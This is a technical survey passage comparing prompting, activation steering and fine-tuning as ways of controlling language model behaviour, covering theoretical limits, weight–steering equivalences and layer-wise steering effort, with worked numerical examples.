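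Yu and colleagues also proved limits that no prompt search can overcome. Some arise because there are more possible answers than prompts. With a vocabulary of three tokens, for example, there are nine possible two-token answers but only three one-token prompts, so those prompts can't produce most of the answers. Other limits appear as texts get very long. If the answer is much longer than the prompt, the prompt hardly changes the average probability of the answer's tokens. If the prompt is much longer than the answer, the model gives nearly the same answer to any question with the same length and last token. The researchers recommend keeping the prompt's length in proportion to the answer's. But the lengths at which these effects begin depend on the model, so a developer can't use the theorems to determine whether a 2,000-token system prompt is too long.

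A prompt found by testing on sample questions may also fail on new ones. Yu and colleagues' bound on this is very conservative because it covers every prompt up to a given length at once. For a ten-token prompt and a vocabulary of 32,000, it requires about 90,000 sample questions for 95% confidence that the prompt's success rate on them is within ten percentage points of its true rate. If one finishes the prompt first and then tests it on new questions, about 185 of them give the same assurance, by a standard statistical bound (Hoeffding's inequality).

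Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) proposed the most optimistic theory of prompting in *Taming AI Bots*. They consider only "meaningful" sentences, roughly those that could be assembled from pieces of text on the internet, and group together sentences with the same meaning. They argue that a well-trained model can reach any meaning, though perhaps with a small probability. This result alone isn't very useful, because a model that samples its tokens gives each of them some chance, so nearly any text is possible after any prompt. If each token of a 100-token reply has a one-in-ten chance, the whole reply has a chance of 1 in 10^100.

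Soatto and colleagues therefore define a stronger property: some prompt produces the meaning almost certainly. They conclude that chatbots have this property too, but they rely on a postulate that, for a well-trained model, meanings going in correspond one-to-one with meanings coming out, so a user can work backwards from the wanted reply to a prompt. This postulate assumes most of what needs to be shown. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) likewise describes the assumptions as strong and notes that the probabilities may be negligible in practice. Bhargava and colleagues objected instead that ruling out meaningless text made the theory hard to apply, and their own search allows any string of tokens.

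### What a prompt cannot change

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, looked for limits inside the network by studying prefix-tuning, which trains a set of vectors and places them in front of the text at every layer. Most prefixes don't match any text, but every text prompt is equivalent to some prefix, so a prompt can't do anything that a prefix can't.

Recall that attention copies information from one position to another. Let A_ij be the share of its attention that position i gives to position j, and t_i the resulting output. If a one-vector prefix s takes a share a of the attention, then

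new share for position j = (1 − a) A_ij

new output = (1 − a) t_i + a W_V s

where W_V is one of the layer's weight matrices. If a word divides its attention among three others as 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the prefix takes half, the shares become 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The ratios stay the same. The prefix can only shrink the layer's original output and add something in a fixed direction. Fine-tuning can change the matrices that determine the ratios.

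Petrov and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to sort digits in ascending order, then tried to make it sort them in descending order. Full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, reached 85% accuracy, while prefix-tuning reached 0%. The model had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and no prefix could reverse that.

Prefixes did much better when the model already had the skill. The researchers trained another small model on four tasks without telling it which one to do: sorting up, sorting down, adding one and adding two. A prefix could select any of the four with at least 90% accuracy. In a deeper model, a prefix produced a new combination, sorting up and then adding one, 93% of the time. But it reached only 1% on a task that required counting how often each digit occurred, which none of the four tasks involved. These results suggest that a prompt can select and combine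 skills a model already has but cannot give it a new one.

This conclusion needs some care for large models because the theorem concerns only one layer. Petrov and colleagues show that a prefix can change attention in the next layer by changing that layer's inputs. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports experiments in which prefixes changed attention in real language models considerably, and longer prefixes changed it more. These results are compatible with the theorem, since a prefix takes attention away from the text and its effects build up over the layers. But they make fixed attention a less convincing explanation of why prefix-tuning often performs badly.

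A year later, the same three researchers reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024) proves that, under mild conditions, a transformer with fixed weights can approximate any function from one sequence to another with the right prefix. *In-Context Universal Approximation, Compositional Generalization, and Algorithm Emulation* has a related result in which the prompt acts as a program that the fixed transformer runs. The conclusions seem to conflict because they differ in who chooses the weights. Yu and colleagues point out that such proofs rely on specially designed transformers, while someone prompting an existing model has to take the weights as they are.

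The results are less encouraging when the weights are already fixed. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that for some single-layer transformers, no prompt can teach the model a certain dataset of two examples, even a prompt made of trained vectors.

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) gives an example of a task that prompting can't fully adapt a model to. The model is trained to predict flips of coins with every possible bias, but the new task has only two kinds of coin, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 80%. An ideal predictor starts out undecided between the two and soon settles on one. A prompt made of coin flips only adds evidence about a single coin, which narrows the model's estimate to one range of biases. It can't leave the model expecting either 20% or 80% and nothing in between. Trained vectors in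 the prompt improved the predictions but also fell short of the optimum. Changing the weights can do more because it can change how the model updates on what it reads.

### What steering and fine-tuning can reach

Choosing a model's input vectors directly can produce more distinct completions than choosing tokens. Petrov and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B each of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary as a one-token prompt and got 24,426 different completions. When they replaced the token's embedding with vectors they chose, they found 46,812 different ten-token completions, and their search was not exhaustive. This method intervenes at the network's input, and steering can do the same at any layer.

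*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that steering almost always puts the model in an internal state that no prompt can produce. Intuitively, all possible prompts can be put in an endless list, while steering strength varies continuously, so a steered state almost never exactly matches one produced by a prompt on the list. The theorem doesn't establish how close a prompt can get to the steered state. Nearly identical states usually lead to the same next token, so a prompt may still be able to produce the same behavior.

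Prompts can get a model to change its own activations, but only crudely. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how well 25 models could adjust their activations when told to. Many could raise a concept's intensity by degrees and sustain it for a whole reply. Almost none could confine the change to a chosen layer, which is easy to do by steering activations from outside. Control over activations did not improve with model size, unlike control over formality. Llama 3.1 8B had the best overall score, and newer models in a family tended to score lower than older ones.

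How much steering can reach depends heavily on what the experimenter may add to the activations. With a free choice of vector, steering can reach any state at a given layer in one step. If the vector is fixed and only its strength can change, steering can reach only the states along a single line through activation space. If refusing, apologizing and changing the subject all lie off that line, no strength will produce them. Some concepts are hard to steer even with a vector made for them. The sampling method in *GenCtrl* would also work for steering and fine-tuning, but *GenCtrl* tests it only on prompts, so there are no comparable coverage figures for steering or fine-tuning.

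Steering can come with a guarantee for every context, as long as one is careful about what the guarantee covers. Cheng, Baroni and Amo Alonso (2024), in *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees*, trained a probe at each layer to estimate the probability that a text is toxic. Whenever the estimate exceeds a limit p, their method adds the smallest vector that brings it back down to p:

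θ = [log(1/p − 1) − w·x] w / ‖w‖²

Here x is the residual stream and w is the direction in which the probe's toxicity estimate falls fastest. In a model with two numbers per position, let w = (1, 1), x = (−2, 1) and p = 0.5. The estimate starts at 0.73, and the formula gives θ = (0.5, 0.5), which lowers the estimate to exactly 0.5.

This works from any starting context, which no one can promise for a prompt. But the guarantee covers only the probe's reading, not the text. If the probe hasn't learned to recognize a certain kind of insult, the model can produce it while every reading stays within the limit. The researchers therefore checked the text itself with a separate classifier.

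Of the three, fine-tuning can teach a model the widest range of behaviors, as the sorting and coin examples suggest. It can also express functions that steering can't. Searching over weights is easier than searching over text, because weights vary continuously and gradient descent can adjust all of them at once. But fine-tuning doesn't guarantee a good result in every context. The fine-tuned Llama model that stopped flattering users on multiple-choice questions was no less sycophantic in open-ended replies.

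Prompts also reach some behavior that the other methods don't. In She and colleagues' anger experiment, prompts worked earlier in training than steering did. More importantly, a prompt can carry information. A developer can tell an assistant to recommend a dietitian whenever a user mentions diabetes, and include the dietitian's phone number. A vector that makes the model less agreeable contains neither the rule nor the number. Fine-tuning could teach the model both, but the developer would have to retrain it whenever the number changed.

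## When do a prompt, a steering vector and a weight change amount to the same thing?

An instruction, a steering vector and a training run can each make a model less likely to endorse the all-dessert diet, and all three do so by changing the numbers in its residual stream. We can therefore write each method's effect as a vector added to what a layer would otherwise have produced. Mathematically, the three methods differ mostly in how that vector depends on the text.

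### Each method as an added vector

Steering with a constant vector is the simplest case. Many components of a transformer compute Wh + b, where h is the incoming vector, W is a weight matrix and b is a fixed vector called the bias. Adding αv to the result gives

Wh + b + αv = Wh + (b + αv)

so steering amounts to changing the bias, as Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Steering Works*. Many current models have no biases, but it is easy to give them one. The equivalence does require steering at every position. Panickssery and colleagues steered only the positions after the user's message, whereas a new bias would also change how the model reads the message.

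Now change the weight matrix instead, by adding the rank-one matrix v aᵀ, where a is another vector:

(W + v aᵀ)h = Wh + (a·h) v

A rank-one weight update vaᵀ adds (a·h)v to the matrix's output, which is steering along v with a strength, a·h, that depends on the matrix's input h. With v = (2, 0) and a = (0.5, 0.5), the update adds (4, 0) for the input (1, 3) and nothing for (1, −1). A rank-8 LoRA update adds eight such vectors, each with its own input-dependent strength. Inside an MLP, h may be a hidden vector rather than the residual stream.

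A prompt acts through attention. Suppose an extra prompt token takes a share λ of the attention at some later position. If t is what attention would have fetched without the token, and u is the token's own contribution (its value vector), the output becomes

(1 − λ)t + λu = t + λ(u − t)

The share λ depends on how well the token's key matches the query, a vector that the model computes from the state at the later position. If t = (1, 0) and u = (0, 2), the push is (−0.5, 1) at a position where λ = 0.5 and (−0.01, 0.02) at one where λ = 0.01. The direction of the push also varies, because t differs between positions.

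| Intervention | Vector added at one position | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Constant steering | αv | Nothing |
| Rank-one weight change | (a·h) v | The state entering the matrix |
| Any weight change ΔW | ΔW h | The state entering the matrix |
| One extra prompt token | λ(u − t) | The query and the rest of the text |

Writing the methods this way also shows how to adjust the strength of fine-tuning. After training, one can multiply the weight change by a number α and use W + αΔW. Xu and colleagues scaled LoRA updates and direct changes to one MLP matrix in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and compared the results with steering. They measured the log-odds of an answer that showed the target trait against one that showed its opposite. For all three methods, the log-odds rose roughly linearly at first as the strength increased, then leveled off. Changing α can therefore give a fine-tuned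 model slightly more or less of a behavior without another training run.

Sometimes the dependence on the input hardly matters. *Efficient LLM Adaptation with Forward-Only Passes* (2026) describes converting weight updates into a shift in a layer's output, applied across token positions, with nearly identical accuracy. A constant shift was evidently a good enough substitute on those tasks, but attempts to replace prompts show that it isn't always enough.

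### Turning an instruction into a weight change

Take one token and one block, meaning an attention layer followed by an MLP. Let z be the attention output at that token without an instruction in the prompt, and z + δ the output with it. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) asked in *Learning without training* whether a change to the MLP's first matrix W could replace the instruction. The change M has to satisfy

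(W + M)z = W(z + δ), or equivalently Mz = Wδ

and the smallest matrix that does so is

M = Wδ zᵀ / ‖z‖²

which has rank one. For example, let W be the identity matrix, z = (2, 0) and δ = (0, 1). Then M has a single nonzero entry, 0.5, and turns (2, 0) into (0, 1) as required. In a real transformer the attention output also goes straight into the residual stream, so an exact replacement needs a vector added to the stream as well. The effect of a prompt on one token is then a rank-one weight change plus a steering vector.

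Dherin and colleagues tested the formula on a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression. When they patched the weights and removed the context, the outputs matched the originals to about one part in a million.

The formula works for any prompt, and even for a network with random weights, because there is always a rank-one matrix that turns a given nonzero vector into any other. The formula therefore can't by itself explain how a model learns from a prompt. The patch also differs for every token. In the example, the patch made for the first token would have no effect on a second token with z = (0, 2), however much the instruction affected that token. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to other token positions and to stacks of blocks, each of which needs its own update.

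A developer who wants to delete the instruction for good needs one patch that works for every token. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) looked for the best compromise in *Transmuting prompts into weights*. They run a set of examples with and without the instruction, record the difference δ_i in attention output for each, and choose the vector with the smallest total squared error. That vector is the mean:

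δ = (1/n) Σ δ_i

This helps justify the standard method for computing steering vectors, which also averages differences between activations. If the contrasting examples differ only in whether an instruction is present, the average difference is the constant vector that best imitates the instruction, as measured by squared error. A similar calculation gives the best fixed weight matrix, which is a sum of rank-one terms. The procedure patches the layers in order, accounting for the patches already made.

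On Gemma 3 1B, ten examples were enough to build a patch that replaced an instruction to add or multiply a list of numbers, and accuracy stayed at 100%. An instruction to rewrite toxic sentences also carried over fairly well. With the patch, 6.2% of the output was toxic, compared with 6.7% with the prompt, although the rewrites kept less of the original meaning. The patch did badly at naming capital cities, where accuracy fell from 79.0% with the prompt to 47.6%.

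Mazzawi and colleagues also tried to store invented facts. The patched model recalled all the facts in a four-entry dictionary and 91% of those in a 32-entry one, but it did much worse when the question used a different template, because the fixed patch had partly fitted the phrasing of the examples. A prompt avoids this problem because attention looks up the relevant entry for each question.

### How closely steering can copy fine-tuning

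In the other direction, one can ask whether an intervention on activations could do what fine-tuning does, and where in a layer it would have to act. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*. They started with the MLP, which in its simple form computes

MLP(m) = W₂ φ(W₁ m)

where m is the vector entering it and φ is a nonlinear function applied to each number separately. A small push Δm on the input changes the output by approximately

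W₂ D W₁ Δm

where D is a diagonal matrix holding the slope of φ at each hidden number. Small changes to the weights instead give

W₂ D ΔW₁ m + ΔW₂ φ(W₁ m)

The first term has the same form as the effect of steering the MLP's input, because both are changes in the hidden numbers that pass through D and W₂. The ΔW₂ term has no counterpart in that effect. Suppose the MLP writes only to the first of the two numbers in the stream. Fine-tuning W₂ can make it write to the second as well. No vector added to the MLP's input can do this, although a vector added after the MLP can change the second number directly. The same holds for the gated MLPs in most current models, which have one more matrix.

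The next choice is between adding the push to the MLP's output and adding it after the whole block, once the MLP's output has rejoined the residual stream. For a constant vector there is no difference, because

m + (MLP(m) + v) = (m + MLP(m)) + v

The site matters only when the steering change is computed from the activations at that site. A change computed after the MLP can depend only on the MLP's output, while one computed after the block can depend on the whole residual stream, including what attention and earlier layers added. In a Llama model, Adila and colleagues found that the MLP's output had only about 40 to 70% of the magnitude of the block's output, depending on the layer. If an MLP output zero for every input, a change computed from its output would be the same for every token.

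They also derived that a linear intervention after the block can closely copy one after the MLP if the MLP keeps similar examples similar and different ones different. Moving the intervention to the end of the block therefore usually loses little. Researchers who steer the residual stream between layers already intervene there.

Their own method replaces the state h after every block with

h + UVh

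where V compresses the state to eight numbers, U expands it again, and training sets both. This is eight steering vectors per layer with input-dependent strengths. It resembles LoRA at least as much as it resembles steering with a fixed vector, even though it leaves the original weights alone.

They tested it on four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and six benchmarks of reading, commonsense reasoning, mathematics and long inputs. It trained at most 0.04% as many parameters as full fine-tuning, and its average accuracy across the benchmarks was within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way to follow instructions won 11.3% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 11.5% after full fine-tuning.

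Much of this success depends on letting the added vector vary with the input. With one trained constant vector per layer, the average gap to full fine-tuning was between 1.7 and 4.7 points. Even those constant vectors were better optimized than the usual steering vector, which is just the difference between two average activations, so the headline figure is weak evidence of how well ordinary steering would do.

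Adila and colleagues also proved that, within one block whose hidden features F(x) stay fixed, steering and fine-tuning can each make changes that the other can't. The block computes x + W₂F(x). Fine-tuning W₂ changes W₂F(x) but leaves x unchanged. Steering after the block multiplies the whole sum by a matrix, so it changes both terms.

Steering and fine-tuning together can make changes that neither can make alone, as a block acting on a single number shows. Let the block output x + W₂F(x), where F keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. With W₂ = 1, the block doubles positive inputs and leaves negative ones unchanged. Suppose we want it to triple positive inputs and double negative ones. Fine-tuning W₂ can't affect the output for negative inputs. Steering multiplies both outputs by the same factor, so the multiplier for positive inputs stays twice the multiplier for negative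 ones. Reducing W₂ to 0.5 and doubling the output gives 2x + F(x), which has the desired effect on both.

Applying the steering matrix A after the block and replacing W₂ with A⁻¹B produces Ax + BF(x) for any B and any invertible A. The published proof mistakenly inverts A − I instead, but the result still holds. Full fine-tuning can also change the features and the other layers, so the restriction that the proof places on one block may not apply to a fully fine-tuned model.

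This suggests training the steering and LoRA parameters together, which Adila and colleagues call joint adaptation. A naive version barely beat either method alone, because early in training the two sets of parameters learned to write in almost the same directions. The researchers then restricted the steering parameters to writing in directions at right angles to those of the LoRA parameters.

With this constraint, joint training beat the separate methods by up to 3.8 points. The largest gap was with Llama-3.2-1B on a benchmark of yes/no reading questions, where joint training scored 88.5% and LoRA 84.7%. But steering alone scored 86.2%, and a LoRA of twice the rank, with slightly more trainable parameters than the joint method, scored 88.4%. On a commonsense benchmark, the larger LoRA beat joint training 64.3% to 59.3%. Joint training scored about half a point higher on grade-school mathematics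 with two of the three models. The proof that the combination is more expressive is sound, but the added expressiveness seems to help little on these tasks.

The researchers acknowledge that their comparison holds only for small changes and may break down for large ones. They also changed both the site within the layer and the number of layers, so the results don't separate the benefit of steering after the block from that of steering every block. They mostly measured accuracy and did not study side effects in depth.

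### Steering that imitates a prompt

A prompt changes a model's activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, so a constant steering vector should imitate it poorly. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured a prompt's effect at each token. They had a model write a reply under an instruction, ran the same reply through the model without the instruction, and took the difference in activations. When Llama-3.2-3B was instructed to be sycophantic, the strength of the effect varied greatly from token to token.

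The pattern was regular enough that they thought one could predict it from the unsteered activations. Their replacement for a prompt adds

α × max(0, w·h + c) × v

to the state h at each token. Apart from the cutoff at zero and the constant c, this is the rank-one weight change from earlier, with w in the role of a. Training adjusts w, c and v so that the steered activations match those produced by the prompt, using only replies in which the prompt worked and the text stayed coherent. One version acts at a single layer and another at all of them.

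On Llama-3.1-8B, they tried to make the model sycophantic, evil or prone to inventing facts, and adjusted the strengths until each method's text was as coherent as prompted text. A language model then scored how strongly each trait came through:

| Method | Trait score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Constant difference-in-means vector, one layer | 30.2 |
| Constant vector trained to match the prompt, one layer | 50.1 |
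| Token-dependent strength, one layer | 74.7 |
| Constant vectors trained to match the prompt, all layers | 91.3 |
| Token-dependent strength, all layers | 96.4 |
| The prompt itself | 95.7 |

Varying the steering strength from token to token helps a lot at one layer but only slightly when steering acts at every layer. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that later layers redistribute the effect of constant steering to the tokens where a prompt would have had it. Their measurements of sycophancy vectors in Llama-3.2-3B fit this idea. At the layer where single-layer steering is applied, the activations are further from the prompted ones than they would be without steering, but a few layers later they are closer. Steering every layer with varying strengths matched the prompt best. From layer 10 onward, its activations were closer to the prompted ones than those from other prompts that asked for the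 same trait in different words.

Steering imitated prompts less successfully for formatting instructions, such as writing in a given number of sections. Gemma-2-9B followed 85.7% of these instructions when they were in the prompt and 71.9% with the best steering method. For several kinds of instruction, training hardly brought the activations closer to the prompted ones, so a single direction per layer probably can't represent them. Some instructions also contain a number, and a vector for "use several sections" doesn't specify how many.

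A prompt comes before the reply and stays in the context, where later tokens can attend to it. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) asked whether changing the state of one existing token could have the same effect on an attention head as adding a new token.

Suppose that, for some query, the last token of the user's message has an attention weight of 1 (before the weights are scaled to sum to one) and a value of (4, 0), and an added prompt token would have a weight of 3 and a value of (0, 4). Without the prompt token, the head's output is the same if the last token has a weight of 4 and the value

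(1 × (4, 0) + 3 × (0, 4)) / 4 = (1, 3)

The last token then has the same effect as both tokens. Zhu and Zhu proved that some steering vector achieves this exactly if one can change how much attention the token attracts without changing its value. But a vector that is exact for one query may be wrong for another. If a query weighted the two tokens 3 to 1 instead, the right value would be (3, 1). The error is at most proportional to the query's distance from the set of queries for which the match is exact. Longer prompts are harder to copy because they add more conditions, and the errors measured on OLMo 3 7B tended to grow with the number of prompt tokens.

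The theorem covers attention in one layer with everything else held fixed, so it doesn't show that a steered model will write what a prompted one would. It did lead Zhu and Zhu to try an experiment they call Prefix Steering (unrelated to prefix-tuning), in which they add an ordinary steering vector either at the last token of the prompt only, or at that token and the next four.

They tested this on four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and five tasks: refusing harmful requests, sentiment, politeness, and two ways of formatting the answer to a mathematics problem. Brief steering often kept much of the effect of steering every token and harmed general ability less. In the mathematics tasks, it could even change the format of an answer that came after long reasoning.

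A short push can be stronger to make up for its length. If steering with strength α covers a set of positions, the matching strength for a single position j is approximately

α × (total attention to all the steered positions) / (attention to position j)

Replacing a strength of 0.1 at 128 equally attended positions would therefore take a strength of 12.8 at a single position. In a test of this replacement on OLMo 3 7B, the predicted strength matched the attention output more closely than any other strength tried. The closest match isn't necessarily the best choice, though, because copying full steering may also copy the damage it does.

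The experiments don't show how the effect lasts. Later tokens may attend to the altered state, as they would to a prompt, or the words already written may influence them, as in the reply that began "Unfortunately".

### Trading examples against steering strength

The size of a prompt and the strength of a steering vector have no common unit, which made control effort hard to compare. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) found something close to an exchange rate in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. In-context learning means picking up a pattern from examples in the prompt. They treat the model as if it were weighing two hypotheses, that it should act out a certain persona or that it should not. Each example in the prompt is evidence for the persona, while steering changes how likely the persona seemed before any evidence. In Bayesian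 reasoning these contributions add up on the log-odds scale:

log-odds of the persona = b + kα + γNᵖ

Here N is the number of examples, α is the steering strength, and b, k, γ and p are constants fitted to the model's behavior. The power p is below 1, so each further example adds less than the one before.

The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of yes/no answers in keeping with a persona, such as a narcissist or someone who believes that life has no meaning, and steered it toward or away from that persona at the same time. The formula predicted the model's average answers at steering strengths left out of the fitting, with a correlation of 0.98 across five personas. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the persona takes over:

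N* = (−(b + kα)/γ)^(1/p)

These predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed crossover points.

With the made-up values b = −4, k = 1, γ = 1 and p = 0.5, an unsteered model needs 16 examples to reach even odds. Steering at α = 1 cuts this to 9 and α = 2 to 4, while α = −1 raises it to 25. The first unit of steering saves seven examples and the second saves five, so the exchange rate between steering and examples is not constant.

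The formula also shows why the same vector can look strong in one test and weak in another. With no examples, raising α from 0 to 1 increases the probability of the persona from about 2% to 5%. With nine examples, the probability goes from 27% to 50%. The log-odds rise by 1 in both cases, so they are a better measure than probabilities for comparing gains across prompts or layers.

This account covers only behaviors with two possible answers and only difference-in-means vectors. It fits averages better than individual replies, and only at moderate steering strengths. On one small model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. The exchange rate applies to examples, and nobody can say how many examples a sentence of instructions equals.

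*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* raises a more basic objection to treating steering and in-context learning as one mechanism. Steering almost surely puts the model in a state that no prompt can produce, so the two must differ inside the model even when the answers look alike. Even a vector built to match a prompted state at one token will almost surely fail to match it at the next. But the formula from Bigelow and colleagues can still be right about behavior, because it predicts the odds of answers, and different internal states can give the same odds. Heyman and Vandeputte's close copies of prompted activations suggest that the internal difference may also be small for some traits.

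### What remains of the three-way division

The line between steering and fine-tuning is partly a matter of convention. A constant steering vector becomes a weight change when someone saves it as a bias, and the trained adapters of Adila and colleagues could be called either. Whether a benchmark finds that steering matches fine-tuning or falls short may therefore depend on whether the researchers let the steering vary with the input. In practice, though, a company can steer one user's conversation without affecting the next, whereas a change to shared weights affects every user until the company switches it off.

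Prompts are harder to replace with a steering vector or a weight change. Fixed vectors and weight patches reproduce a prompt's effect well when the instruction requires much the same thing at every token, as with a personality trait, or one operation on every input, as with addition. They do worse when the model has to pick out a particular item, like a capital city or the number of sections requested. A developer can reasonably replace "be less flattering" with a vector, but should leave the dietitian's phone number in the prompt.

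The effect of a small rank-one weight change that writes v into the residual stream after layer k passes through the same later layers as the effect of steering along v at that point, so both have the same gain g_k. The weight change has strength a·h at each token instead of α. Measurements of which layers respond most to steering are therefore also informative about small weight changes that write in the same direction.

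## Which layers need the least effort, and is it better to use several?

The gain at a layer depends on what every layer after it does with the push. If an experimenter adds a steering direction v_k just before layer k of a model with L layers, and the final measurement is the component along a direction c, the gain is

g_k = c · (A_L … A_{k+1} A_k v_k)

Here each A is a layer's Jacobian. Because it is the identity matrix plus a correction, part of the push travels to the output unchanged. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) separates this part from the effect of the later layers' responses, which can strengthen the push or cancel it. Suppose a model has one number per position and three layers, which multiply any small change by 1.5, 1.5 and 0.2. A push of 1 before the first layer ends up as 0.45, before the second as 0.3 and before the third as 0.2. If further training made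 the third layer multiply changes by 1 instead, all three results would be five times as large, even though the first two layers had not changed.

### Measuring the gains

Nettasinghe and Joseph tested whether a small linear model could predict these gains. In GPT-2-large, the residual stream has 1,280 numbers per position, so each Jacobian has more than 1.6 million entries. They kept only 32 directions at each layer. The first is the concept direction, the difference between the mean last-token activations for two classes of text, such as toxic and harmless comments. The other 31 are directions in which the layers tend to send a push that began along the concept direction. This shrinks each Jacobian to a 32-by-32 matrix, and multiplying these matrices gives the predicted gain for each layer.

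To measure the real gains, they added 0.1 times the concept direction before layer k, subtracted the same amount in a second run, and calculated

g_k ≈ [score with +0.1 − score with −0.1] / 0.2

The score is the component of the last token's final vector along the final concept direction. Finding the concept directions, building the linear model and measuring the gains each used a separate set of prompts.

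They repeated this for ten tasks, including sentiment, toxicity, irony and yes/no questions, on three sizes of GPT-2. The rank correlation between predicted and measured gains, which is 1 when both put the layers in the same order, averaged about 0.77 on the smallest model, 0.81 on the medium one and 0.995 on GPT-2-large. They conclude that larger models are easier to approximate with a small linear model. Extrapolating this trend to current models would be risky, because all three models come from one old family and the largest has under a billion parameters. Most of the increase also came between the medium and large models, and some tasks didn't improve steadily with size.

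In some tasks, the gain rose almost steadily toward the last layers, while in others it had a broad plateau across the middle and late layers, so no fixed rule such as "steer the last layer" would suit them all.

Nettasinghe and Joseph then made the strength at each layer proportional to its predicted gain, following the minimum-energy formula. They ran this schedule in the full GPT-2-large and scaled it up until the concept score had moved by the required amount. On every task and for every target, it took the least effort or tied for the least. Equal injection at all layers often took two to five times as much, and injection at the last layer alone often took ten times as much. Injection at early layers or at randomly chosen single layers often took even more.

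A little algebra shows how gains could produce ratios like these. In a linear model, equal injection takes

L × (sum of squared gains) / (sum of gains)²

times the least possible effort. Suppose 9 of GPT-2-large's 36 layers had the same gain and the rest had none. Equal injection would then take 4 times the minimum, and steering one of the nine good layers alone would take 9 times the minimum. The comparison did not include the best single layer for each task, which would have been a fairer rival than the last layer or a random one.

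The score also describes only one vector at one token. The experiments don't show whether GPT-2 went on to write more toxic or more ironic text, which is what a user would notice.

### What counts as effort

Whether steering several layers takes less effort than steering one depends partly on the formula used to measure effort. Using the sum of squared strengths favors spreading the push over several layers. In the earlier three-layer example, steering layer 2 alone took a strength of 3, and the least-effort schedule used strengths of 0.67, 1.33 and 1.33. Spreading the push this way lowers the sum of squares from 9 to 4 but raises the plain sum from 3 to 3.33. The plain sum is always lowest when the whole push is applied at the layer with the highest gain.

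Comparing vector lengths across layers is also questionable, because the residual stream tends to get longer with depth. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) explains that if every layer adds an independent vector of length 1, the total after n layers has a length of about √n, which is 2 after 4 layers and 6 after 36. Most layers rescale the stream before using it, so a push of fixed length has less effect where the stream is longer. *Line of Sight* (2025) found that pushes of the same size had less effect in deeper layers of a model that handles both images and text.

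A common remedy is to measure the push as a fraction of the activation's own length. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) steers with

h′ = h + α‖h‖v

where v has length 1, so α = 0.1 means a push one tenth as long as the activation. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) keeps the raw strength for steering and reports the relative strength beside it, which seems the most useful practice for readers who want to compare layers.

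This choice can change which layers look efficient. If n_k is the typical length of the stream at layer k, and effort is the sum of (α_k/n_k)², the best strengths are proportional to g_k n_k² instead of g_k, so more of the steering goes to layers where the stream is long. If last-layer injection takes ten times the raw effort of a schedule that steers layers where the stream is half as long, it takes only 2.5 times the relative effort. Heyman and Vandeputte found that a prompt's effect on the activations also grows with depth in absolute terms, which is some reason to prefer the relative measure.

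But a fraction that is safe at one layer can be too strong at another. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the size of the push scales with the typical activation length, which was about 75 at layer 22 of a 2-billion-parameter model and about 188 at layer 24. The same coefficients therefore pushed about 2.5 times as hard at layer 24, and the output became incoherent.

One can instead measure how much a push changes the model's predictions. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. For a small push δh, *FishBack* (2026) derives

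KL ≈ ½ δhᵀ G δh, with G = Jᵀ H J

where J is the combined Jacobian of the remaining layers and H describes how sensitive the next-token probabilities are to the final vector. As *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) shows, this is half the variance of the changes in the tokens' scores. If two tokens have a probability of 50% each and a push raises one score by 0.2, the variance is 0.01 and the divergence about 0.005. A push that raises both scores by 0.2 leaves the probabilities alone and costs nothing, however long the vector is.

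*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) compared steps chosen by KL divergence with steps chosen by vector length on 16 models. For the same change in the target, the steps chosen by KL divergence accumulated about 11 to 127 times less KL divergence. They were bound to do better on the measure they minimize, but the size of the difference suggests that vector length is a poor guide to disturbance. However, the KL formula holds only for small pushes, and it counts the change the experimenter wants as well as the side effects.

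Average effort can also hide difficult cases. *RAPTOR* (2026) calculates, at each layer, the smallest steering strength that moves a probe's reading to a target. The median was in the single digits or low tens, but a few combinations of layer and prompt needed far more.

### One layer or several

The usual argument for steering at several layers is that later layers may partly undo a change made at an earlier one. *CircuitSteer* (2026) adds matching vectors at successive layers to keep the residual stream from returning to its unsteered trajectory between them.

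Experiments on newer models give mixed results. *First-Order Steering* (2026) derives steering vectors from weight changes. Steering at all layers instead of one raised the average rate at which the output showed the requested behavior from 64.7% to 81.2% on a Qwen model, barely changed it on a Gemma model (32.0% to 34.3%) and lowered it from 42.5% to 35.4% on a Mistral model. The best number of layers can also depend on how the vector is made. On multiple-choice questions, *Where to Steer* (2026) found that two layers worked best with contrastive activation addition, while a single layer worked better with vectors from a method called L2S.

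Many such comparisons change the total amount of steering along with the number of layers. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (Nelwan and Wicaksono, 2026) tests both equal strength at every chosen layer and a schedule that holds effort constant. The experiments steered two models with 8 billion parameters, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Aya-Expanse-8B, on yes/no questions about six traits, such as whether the model claims to be conscious. One test steered the layers with the largest average effects, each at full strength. On the consciousness questions, Llama's probability of giving the desired answer was 81.7% without steering, 89.2% with one layer steered, 88.7% with two and 73.6% with three.

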